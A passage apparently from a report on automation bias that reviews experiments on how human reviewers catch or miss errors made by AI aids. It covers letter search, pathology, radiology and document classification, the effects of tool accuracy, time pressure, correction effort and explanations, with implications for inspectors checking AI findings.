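Like the trainee, a reviewer who works with a good tool sees that almost every finding they check is right. As the tool improves, they may check less carefully and become more likely to miss the errors it still makes. Researchers at Sandia tested this by varying the tool's accuracy widely in their letter-search task.

### The letter-search experiments

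*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with paid online participants. Each person viewed 120 images of ten letters on a cloudy grey background and decided whether any of the letters was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters, which the researchers called Ls, looked similar but had an off-centre crossbar. Sixty percent of the images contained a T.

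In the first experiment, 37 people working without an aid answered correctly 80% of the time and found about 74% of the Ts. Gastelum and colleagues reported unaided accuracy of 79% in the laboratory's earlier safeguards paper.

In the second experiment, 208 people saw a blue box around any letter that a simulated aid had identified as a T. They knew that the aid might sometimes be wrong. It was correct on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. A third of its errors were false alarms (a box around an L in an image with no T), a third were misses (a T with no box), and a third were boxes around an L in an image that did contain a T.

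| Aid's accuracy | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy of someone who always followed the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

The values in the last column follow from the number of errors of each kind. They are higher than the aid's own accuracy because a box around the wrong letter still leads to the right answer if the image has a T elsewhere.

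People with an aid that was right only half the time scored 87%, against 80% for those without one, so even this aid seemed to help. When it drew a box around the target, they didn't have to search, and when it drew one around an L, they could reject it at a glance. However, the second experiment, unlike the first, used only workers with a top rating on the recruitment website, so better workers may account for some of the gain. Ordinary workers in the later experiments averaged between 80% and 91%, depending on the condition, but with an aid that was right 70% of the time, and none of them used one that was right only half the time.

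Gastelum and colleagues conclude that developers of safeguards tools should aim for reasonable accuracy and not hold a tool back for small improvements. The table partly supports this, since raising the aid's accuracy from 50% to 95% added only ten points to the participants' accuracy. But it also shows that participants contributed less of their own judgment when the aid was better. With the worst aid, they did 20 points better than someone who followed every box, while with the best aid they did no better than someone who never looked at the letters.

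### Fewer errors, but fewer of them caught

Participants in the second experiment caught the following shares of the aid's errors:

| Aid's accuracy | False alarms caught | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% |

People using the 95% aid also caught significantly fewer false alarms than people using the 50% aid, although they only had to look inside the box. In the first experiment, people without an aid overlooked about 26% of the Ts, which gives a rough baseline for misses. People with the 90% aid overlooked 48% of the Ts it had missed, so the aid seems to account for about 22 of those 48 percentage points.

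These figures are less reliable than they appear, because each person with the 90% aid saw only four misses and four false alarms. The later experiments also gave mixed results. In the third, some groups of ordinary workers had an aid that made only false alarms or only misses. As its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, the share of false alarms they caught fell from 78% to 64%, and the share of misses from 48% to 37%, but the overall effect of accuracy was not statistically significant. Gastelum and colleagues say that an experiment of this design replicated the decline, which is too strong a claim. In the fifth experiment, people caught fewer false alarms with the 70% aid than with the more accurate aids. Matzen and colleagues suggest that ordinary workers caught so few errors to begin with that there was not always room for a further drop.

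Averages can also hide people who check almost nothing. Among the groups that saw only false alarms, five people accepted all or nearly all of them when the aid was 70% accurate, and 11 did so when it was 90% accurate. Each group had only about 30 people. An average catch rate of 64% may therefore combine a majority who checked almost every box with a minority who checked hardly any. An inspectorate where this happens would do better to identify the few inspectors who don't check than to lecture all of them.

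Among people using an aid that was 50% accurate, those who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67% of the images where it erred, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. Their high opinion of the aid may have led them to search less, or they may have formed that opinion because they had noticed fewer of its errors.

### When a better tool is worth the loss of scrutiny

If an aid improves, reviewers can become much less careful and still end up with fewer errors. Suppose an aid is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers accept 30% of its wrong findings. Ignoring any correct findings they reject, the final error rate is 20% × 30%, or 6%. If a better aid is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers accept 60% of its wrong findings, the final error rate is 5% × 60%, or 3%.

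| Out of 1,000 findings | Aid wrong 20% of the time | Aid wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings | 200 | 50 |
| Caught by reviewers | 140 | 20 |
| Accepted by reviewers | 60 | 30 |

The better aid leads to fewer final errors as long as its error rate falls by a larger factor than the acceptance rate rises. Here the error rate falls to a quarter while acceptance only doubles. Even if the reviewers had stopped checking altogether, the final error rate would have been 5%, still below the 6% with the less reliable aid.

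The reviewers' work looks much less worthwhile, though, because they now catch one error in every 50 findings they read, instead of one in every seven. A manager who looks only at these figures might well cut review time. That would be a mistake if the remaining errors are especially serious, or if somebody is causing them on purpose. A state that manages to produce a wrong finding now has a 60% chance of getting it past the reviewer, up from 30%. The better aid protects against such a state only if it also makes wrong findings at least twice as hard to produce.

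People may not match their reliance closely to a tool's accuracy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten diagrams by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the same success rates, using the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so its value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only six. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their ability to do so. It also concerns the decision to use a tool, which may not predict how carefully people check the output of one they already have.

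### Why misses are harder to catch than false alarms

People in the letter-search experiments caught false alarms more often than misses in almost every condition. Gastelum and colleagues attribute this to what each check involves. A reviewer checking a box has to look only at the letter it marks, but confirming that an image without a box contains no T requires examining every letter. Similarly, a tool that reports that a model has breached a limit can cite the transcripts that show the breach, but when it reports no breach, it has no particular passage to cite.

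Response times support this account. In the groups that saw only false alarms, people answered faster when they were wrong than when they were right, so they had probably accepted the box without looking properly. In the groups that saw only misses, wrong answers took about as long as right ones, so many of these people had apparently searched for the T and failed to find it. More care would help with the false alarms, but for many of the misses people would also need an easier way to search.

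Part of the gap comes from the letters themselves, since even unaided people made more mistakes on images with a T than on images without one. But the same difference may exist in medicine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, cites reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

Matzen and colleagues also tried to direct people's attention with different instructions. The table shows the share of misses that participants caught in the fourth and fifth experiments.

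| Instruction | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify all images correctly | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Look out for the aid's errors in general | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Look out for the aid's misses in particular | 30% | 31% | 32% |

Warning people specifically about misses did little, while telling them that images without a T mattered most worked better. The second instruction may have helped more because it gave people a task, which was to confirm for themselves that each unboxed image had no T, whereas the warning gave no guidance on where to spend their time. People given the second instruction spent longer on the unboxed images.

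Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results suggest that instructions can reduce it, but not by enough. Even with the best instruction, aided participants found well under the 74% of Ts that unaided participants found. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the experiments excluded anyone who failed attention checks or scored below 60%. In the later experiments, this removed more than a third of the unaided participants but only about an eighth of the aided ones. A careless person with an aid could pass by following the boxes.

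### More false alarms in exchange for fewer misses

Because reviewers are bad at catching what the tools miss, Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting safeguards tools to flag more cases, even if more of the flags are false. An inspector who is unsure about a flag will normally ask a colleague or a specialist, who can dismiss it, but nothing in the ordinary workflow brings a missed item back to anyone's attention.

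False alarms may also keep reviewers alert when errors are rare. In the third experiment, when a third of the 90% aid's errors were false alarms, people caught 50% of the false alarms and 26% of the misses. When two-thirds were false alarms, they caught 89% of the false alarms and 44% of the misses. The improvement on misses was not statistically significant, and there was no such pattern with the 70% aid.

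But people may stop paying attention to a tool that raises too many false alarms. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation. They add that designers often set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the problem is.

To see why rarity matters, suppose that 20 of 2,000 reports conceal a breach:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
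|---|---|---|
| Breaches flagged | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Sound reports flagged | 99 (5%) | 396 (20%) |
| Share of flags that are real | 1 in 7 | 1 in 22 |

If inspectors investigate every flag properly, the loose threshold finds three more breaches than the strict one. If the many false alarms lead them to investigate only 80% of the flags, it finds about 15, which is fewer than the strict threshold finds with full attention. The inspectors would also have investigated 332 flags instead of 115. Gastelum's advice therefore depends on whether an inspectorate has enough staff to keep taking flags seriously. The older mammography software is an example of a tool that produced far too many false marks.

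False alarms also take time away from other work. Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people had to track a target while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. They did worse with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses, because they had to evaluate every alert, and they made more errors even on the alerts that were correct. They relied less on the aid prone to misses and watched the raw data. Misses may therefore do less harm where people can easily monitor the underlying evidence, as they could in that experiment.

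### Rare problems and steady performance

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the 2005 experiment that made it widely known, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. People then missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to the 2025 paper *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

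*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards. The effect may be even stronger for extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

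Researchers have suggested several causes. One is habit, since someone who has answered "nothing there" dozens of times in a row can press the button before they finish looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) accepts this explanation in some circumstances. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Some of the change may also be reasonable. If only one image in 100 contains a target, a shape that looks vaguely like one probably isn't, so people should want clearer evidence before they report it.

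A good tool makes problems even rarer in the cases it clears. Suppose that 1% of cases contain a problem and the tool flags 90% of those. Only about one in 1,000 cleared cases then contains a problem, roughly a tenth of the original rate. The prevalence effect predicts that people reviewing the cleared cases will miss a larger share of the remaining problems.

The same thing happened in the letter-search experiments. Although 60% of the images contained a T, the share among images without a box depended on the aid. With the 50% aid, 20 of the 48 unboxed images contained one (42%), but with the 95% aid only two did (4%). The prevalence effect could therefore explain why people caught fewer of the aid's misses as it improved, even if their opinion of it had not changed.

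The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of images with many targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms, so it may have made people readier to report a target without making them better at recognising one. This adds to the worry that training with many planted errors will teach reviewers to reject too much.

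All of these tasks involve searching pictures, usually for a few seconds at a time. An inspector who spends days on a report could be less prone to hasty answers, but also has more time to lose concentration. The prevalence effect is a good reason to expect trouble with rare errors in reports, but an inspectorate cannot use these experiments to estimate how many it would miss.

How closely people check a tool depends on its consistency as well as its average accuracy. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people did two flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored for engine faults. They were worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied over time. Consistent performance gives people no reason to look again, even when it is mediocre. An inspectorate should therefore expect scrutiny to fade during a long run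 of uneventful reports.

### Competing tasks

People in the 1993 experiment detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the system was reliable. This strongly supports the view that people stop checking because other work needs their attention. If this result held everywhere, an inspectorate could prevent most automation bias by giving inspectors one report at a time and no other work.

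Other research suggests that this would not be enough. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, report that when people showed automation bias while doing a single task, the task usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the machine's findings were hard to verify. A person can check an engine gauge at a glance, but checking a diagnosis means remembering and comparing several pieces of evidence, which can use up their attention even without a second task. People also accepted many errors in the letter search, which was a single task. Lyell and Coiera caution that few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

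*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that neither interruptions nor task complexity affected automation bias in the experiment with medical students who wrote simulated prescriptions. An inspector who reviews transcripts in a quiet office may therefore be no less prone to this bias than a busy one.

Reviewers may not notice that they are doing less work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Review could feel easier with a tool because it has removed drudgery or because reviewers have stopped checking.

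### Time pressure

The experiment on 28 pathology experts also tested time pressure (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*). The experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images by themselves. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images with an AI that was highly accurate on only about half of them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

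| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right assessments changed to wrong ones after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its figure) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

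The AI made the experts more accurate overall, which the count of changed assessments could not show. The countdown made experts rely on the AI significantly more, but it did not increase the number of cases in which the AI led an expert to abandon a correct assessment. In those cases, experts' estimates were further from the truth with the countdown. Each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so that difference could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for increased reliance is stronger.

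Relying more on the AI may have been a sensible way for the experts to cope with the lack of time. The countdown lowered their accuracy by 1.7 points when they worked alone but by only 0.5 points when they had the AI, although the difference between these losses was not statistically significant.

Other results on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. Time limits strengthened anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, in one study but made no difference in another, on consumer prices. The type of task may explain some of the conflict, since a hurried person saves time by accepting a finding that appears automatically but may ignore one that takes time to open and read. This explanation is only a guess, and the evidence does not yet support a general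 rule.

A countdown also differs from the time pressure pathologists normally feel, which comes from having many samples waiting and lets them spend longer on a difficult one. Inspectors would be in a similar position. They might hurry the easy cases to leave more time for the hard ones, or fail to recognise the hard cases because the machine's report makes them look easy.

### The effort of correcting an error

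Rejecting a finding often creates extra work, such as writing a justification or finding the right answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects reviewers by having 2,784 participants check AI suggestions. Each person saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

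People who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but Beck and colleagues found no significant difference after adjusting for other factors. The extra step made people less willing to reject any figure, right or wrong, so the result doesn't simply show that extra effort made reviewers worse.

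Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so catching errors made up more than half of the task. With a tool that is rarely wrong, requiring corrections could improve overall accuracy even more by preventing needless rejections, while still letting additional errors through. An inspectorate that cares mainly about missed breaches should be wary of that improvement.

The difficulty of the check had a much larger effect than the extra typing. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as valid, although the rules were on the screen. Applying a definition takes more understanding than comparing two numbers. Only 21% of people accepted a figure in one table that looked wrong but was correct. People who find such checks difficult may therefore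 reject good findings as well as accept bad ones.

Early errors made no clear difference to how people checked emissions tables. Whether the first three figures were wrong or right, people treated the next seven in much the same way. In the simulated space capsule, by contrast, students who had seen the aid fail were more likely to catch a later error. Those students had watched the system fail at a task they had practised, whereas many people checking the tables may not have realised that the early figures were wrong.

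Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether findings are right and another correct the rejected ones. Reviewers could then no longer avoid extra work by accepting a doubtful finding. The study did not test this arrangement, and its results suggest that reviewers would also reject more correct findings.

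## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

If checking a finding takes too much work, the machine could give its reasons, so that a reviewer who sees a bad one might reject the verdict based on it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But explanations may persuade people even when they are unsound, and a wrong verdict could then do more harm with an explanation than without one. More detail made Israeli soldiers as willing to approve an AI system's targets as a human officer's, which is an improvement only if the targets are genuine.

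### Specialists who classify documents

Derivative classifiers are specialists who decide whether a document contains classified information by comparing it with an official guide. Because they apply written rules to technical text, their work is more like a treaty inspector's than the work of most participants in these experiments is. At Sandia, Stites, Howell and Baxley tested how software suggestions affect these specialists (*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, 2023).

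In the first study, 14 human classifiers read 24 excerpts of about ten lines each, and 16 of the excerpts were classified. Half of the excerpts came with a correct label, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none, to provide an unaided baseline. Some labels came from a machine-learning model, which showed each label with a score, a list of key terms and highlighting in the text. The others came from a rule-based model, which cited the rules in the guide that made a text classified, so it cited and highlighted nothing when it labelled a text "unclassified".

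When the machine-learning model wrongly labelled a classified excerpt "unclassified", the specialists' detection of classified text fell 25% below baseline. Sandia withheld the actual accuracy for security reasons, so the 25% is a relative change, as in a hypothetical fall from 80% to 60%. When the wrong label came from the rule-based model, without an explanation, detection did not fall significantly. Stites and colleagues conclude that specialists were more likely to accept a wrong label when the model gave them more information.

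The study does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because the wrong labels with and without an explanation came from different kinds of model, and the specialists may have found one kind more credible. The study was also very small. Each specialist saw only four classified excerpts with a wrong label, presumably two from each model, so the study could easily have missed a fall in the condition without an explanation. The paper reports no significant difference between the two wrong-label conditions.

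The way the researchers created the wrong labels may partly explain the result. They changed the verdict but kept the term list and highlighting that accompanied the right one, so the highlighting looked the same whether the label was right or wrong. It may even have marked the words that made the text classified, which a careful reader could have used to find the mistake. But anyone who took highlighting as a sign that the software had worked correctly would have become more confident for no good reason.

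The software did less harm when it labelled an unclassified excerpt "classified" than when it made the opposite mistake. The specialists took longer to reach the right answer, probably because they were looking for something they thought they had overlooked, but they were not significantly less accurate.

In the second study, seven specialists read whole documents of up to 113 pages, using only the rule-based model. In an interactive version of the guide, they could click on a note to jump to the passage that had triggered a rule. Correct suggestions for classified documents doubled their accuracy and cut their review time by 42%. With wrong suggestions, accuracy was 14% above baseline, but the confidence interval ran from 85% below to 113% above, which is too wide to show whether wrong suggestions helped or hurt. Stites and colleagues suggest that the interactive guide may have helped specialists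 reach the right answer despite the model's errors.

The specialists were also more confident when they agreed with a wrong "unclassified" label than when they rightly rejected one. Nobody saw more than two wrong labels, so this pattern may not replicate. It is plausible, though, because people normally have good reason to feel surer when an adviser agrees with them. If it is real, an inspectorate that rechecked only the cases its inspectors felt unsure about would recheck the errors they had caught and skip the ones they had accepted.

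### Images that show where a model looked

A common way to explain a medical AI's output is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows which parts of an image most influenced that output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice that a model was using the wrong information.

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or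 over. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps. The table shows how accuracy changed from the unaided baseline of 73%.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the model was biased, heatmaps restored only about a fifth of the accuracy clinicians had lost, and the gain was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The true benefit could be moderate, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no AI.

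The heatmaps contained clear clues. In one example from the University of Michigan, the biased model had predicted pneumonia from the patient's age, and the heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density indicates age, instead of the lungs. Unlike the highlighting at Sandia, this explanation looked different when the model went wrong. To benefit from it, a clinician had to notice the odd highlighting, realise that the model had used irrelevant information, discard the prediction and then diagnose the patient without help. Many may have failed at the second step, since two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

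Another experiment, with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and then saw advice, supposedly from an AI, that was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the areas that supported the suggested diagnosis, and the other saw a typical image of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray. Three radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds of explanation to look like the output of a good system.

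| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | about 19 seconds | about 23 seconds |

Physicians were quicker to agree with the advice when it was explained with boxes rather than examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. Boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right, but accuracy did not differ significantly when it was wrong. Overall, physicians were right about 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with examples, so a hospital could reasonably prefer boxes. However, physicians did not catch errors well with either kind of explanation. The experiment had no group without explanations and did not record unaided answers, so it cannot show whether either kind was better or worse than advice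 alone.

A box may not expose an error because it directs the reader to the area that supports the machine's answer, and the evidence against that answer may be somewhere else. This may explain the results for one of the cases, in which the patient had a collapsed left lung but the advice was pneumonia in the lower part of that lung. Only 4 of the 19 physicians who saw this advice with a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 74 of the 77 who saw the right advice with a box.

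Several experiments have found that explanations add little to average accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the further gain was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised the accuracy of 109 clinicians from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations again produced no significant further gain. Average accuracy can stay about the same even when the number of errors people catch changes.

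### How an explanation can persuade

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. It concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't make their decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. In one experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps on mammograms improved accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists seem to have focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

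Making explanations more or less detailed does not reliably help reviewers catch errors. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment on choosing job candidates in which complex explanations overloaded people, and one with psychiatrists in which very simple explanations were the most misleading. Their review included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so it may overstate how often explanations fail. It also summarises the experiments without estimating an average effect.

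Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), looked for the psychological cause. They asked 200 people online to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI set up to be right half the time. About half of the people also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer.

These explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who thought it more transparent were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, and the increase was the same whether they switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to separate two opposing effects on the switches from right to wrong. Perceived transparency by itself was associated with fewer of them. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the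 result, and both of those were associated with more switches from right to wrong. This indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

Explanations could plausibly mislead people in this way, but the experiment does not show that these explanations did. As in Skitka's experiment, people gave their opinions only after the task, so their behaviour may have caused their opinions rather than the other way around. Seeing the explanations correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), which in a group of 200 could easily be due to chance.

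### When explanations make checking cheaper

The most encouraging results come from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, often without realising it. On this view, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task alone. For example, when an AI answers a question about a passage, reading its written explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage.

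They tested this idea with mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was correct. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, participants who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 squares wide) than in easy mazes (10 squares wide). The highlighted path made no difference in either, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the hardest mazes (50 squares wide). Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes too, so the results only partly support their theory.

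In later studies, explanations that were easier to use reduced over-reliance more. For example, a highlighted path is easier to follow than a written list of moves such as "left, up, right", which the reader has to trace one by one. Offering more money for right answers also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions.

A simple calculation shows how the theory works. Suppose that a wrong answer costs a person 100 points and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Accepting its answers unchecked then costs 20 points on average, so checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 20 points' worth of effort. The effort figures in this table are invented:

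| | Effort to solve the maze alone | Effort to check the explanation | Best choice without the explanation | Best choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 5 | 3 | Solve it | Check the path |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 60 | 10 | Accept the answer | Check the path |
| Hard maze, written moves | 60 | 40 | Accept the answer | Accept the answer |

The second row is the only row where the explanation leads someone to check an answer they would otherwise have accepted. In the easy maze, they would have found the error anyway.

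By the same calculation, explanations should help less when the tool is very reliable. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, a reviewer who accepted all its answers would lose just two points on average, so checking even the highlighted path wouldn't be worth the effort. Explanations could then keep people checking only if the check were nearly effortless or the reviewer cared much more about each error. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 80% in most of their experiments, so their results don't test this prediction.

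### Arguments and checkable evidence

The effort of checking cannot fully explain why reviewers accept wrong findings. A clinician can see in seconds that a heatmap highlights bones instead of lungs, yet the heatmaps did little to reduce errors. The boxes on the X-rays saved physicians time, but the physicians seem to have agreed with the findings faster instead of using that time to check them.

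The highlighted path also let people check the AI's answer directly, because if the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right. They didn't need to know how the AI found the path or whether it was generally reliable. A heatmap, by contrast, shows what influenced the model. A clinician who sees that the model relied on the lungs, or on the bones, still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia.

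It therefore helps to distinguish an argument for a verdict from a pointer to evidence that the reviewer can check. An argument gives reasons to believe the verdict, while a pointer identifies where to look and what should be there if the verdict is right. "The model stayed within the limit because its answers were too vague to help an attacker" is an argument. "Answers 12, 40 and 77 came closest to the limit" is a pointer, provided that the reviewer can open those answers. Explanations often contain both, and a detailed argument can serve as a series of pointers if its claims about the evidence are specific.

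An explanation can expose errors only if it looks different when the verdict is wrong and the reviewer recognises the difference. The table shows whether the experiments above met these requirements and the condition about effort.

| Explanation | Would a reviewer see a difference if the verdict were wrong? | Is checking it much easier than doing the task? | Effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
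| Path through a hard maze | Yes, it crosses a wall | Yes | Helped |
| Highlighted terms in a ten-line excerpt | No, the terms stay the same | No, the whole text is short | May have made it worse |
| Heatmap from a biased model | Yes, but only if they know what it means | Not for the diagnosis itself | No significant effect |
| Box on an X-ray | Not reliably | Only if the box is in the right place | No better than a typical example |
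| Contributions of a car's features | Not reliably | No | No clear effect |

The results fit both conditions, but this is weak support because it is easy to decide after the fact that an explanation was hard to check. Someone who knew only that a heatmap takes seconds to read might have predicted that it would work. The one clear success also came from an artificial task in which every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A better test would be to measure beforehand how long experts need to check a finding with and without an explanation, then see whether the time saved predicts how many planted errors they catch.

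Sandia's second study nearly met the conditions under which explanations should help. A link to the passage that triggered a rule saves a lot of reading in a 100-page document, and a specialist can compare that passage with the rule. But the link helps most when the software has flagged a document, because a cleared document has no such passage.

In cleared cases, pointers can narrow the search, for instance by listing the answers that came closest to a limit. But the machine selects those answers, so if it misread the one that shows a breach, that answer probably won't be listed. Pointers are therefore likely to help reviewers more with rejecting false alarms than with finding misses.

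How a tool presents evidence can also affect whether people look at it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants checked less when the dashboard gave a single combined matching score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those who checked more thoroughly made better decisions, although the format had no significant effect on decision quality.

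### Written reasoning from language models

Language models can argue fluently for almost any verdict, which might make the problem worse, depending on the form of the argument. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues that suggests this dependence. In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI, while others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

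| Format of the advice | Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short justifications | 2.5 points | 65% for its first choice |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% |

Only the step-by-step format brought a clear improvement over working without AI. Radiologists who saw it were the most likely to follow correct advice. Those who saw the list of five were the most likely to follow wrong advice. This pattern suggests that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists tell correct advice from wrong, because if it had only been more persuasive, it should have increased agreement with wrong advice too.

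However, the three groups did not receive equally good advice. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, on five when it gave a single diagnosis, and on seven when it ranked five possible diagnoses, counting only its first choice. Some of the 12.2-point gain may come from better answers rather than better explanations. Some of the mistakes were also on different cases, and those in the step-by-step group may have been easier to spot. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, researchers would have to give every group the same diagnoses and vary only the explanation.

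The result fits the distinction between arguments and evidence. Step-by-step reasoning about a scan usually refers to particular features, and a radiologist who can see the scan can check whether they are there. A list of five diseases gives the radiologist less to check and may keep them from thinking of a sixth. The reasoning would be much less useful to someone who could not see the scan. Similarly, an inspector who had the agents' report but no access to the transcripts could judge only whether the argument sounded right.

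## Whether second readings, disagreement prompts and accountability help

Someone who reads a persuasive report before looking at the evidence may never form a view of their own. An inspectorate could try to prevent this, for example by hiding the machine's findings at first or adding a second reader. These remedies take time, and some make reviewers reject more correct findings.

### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

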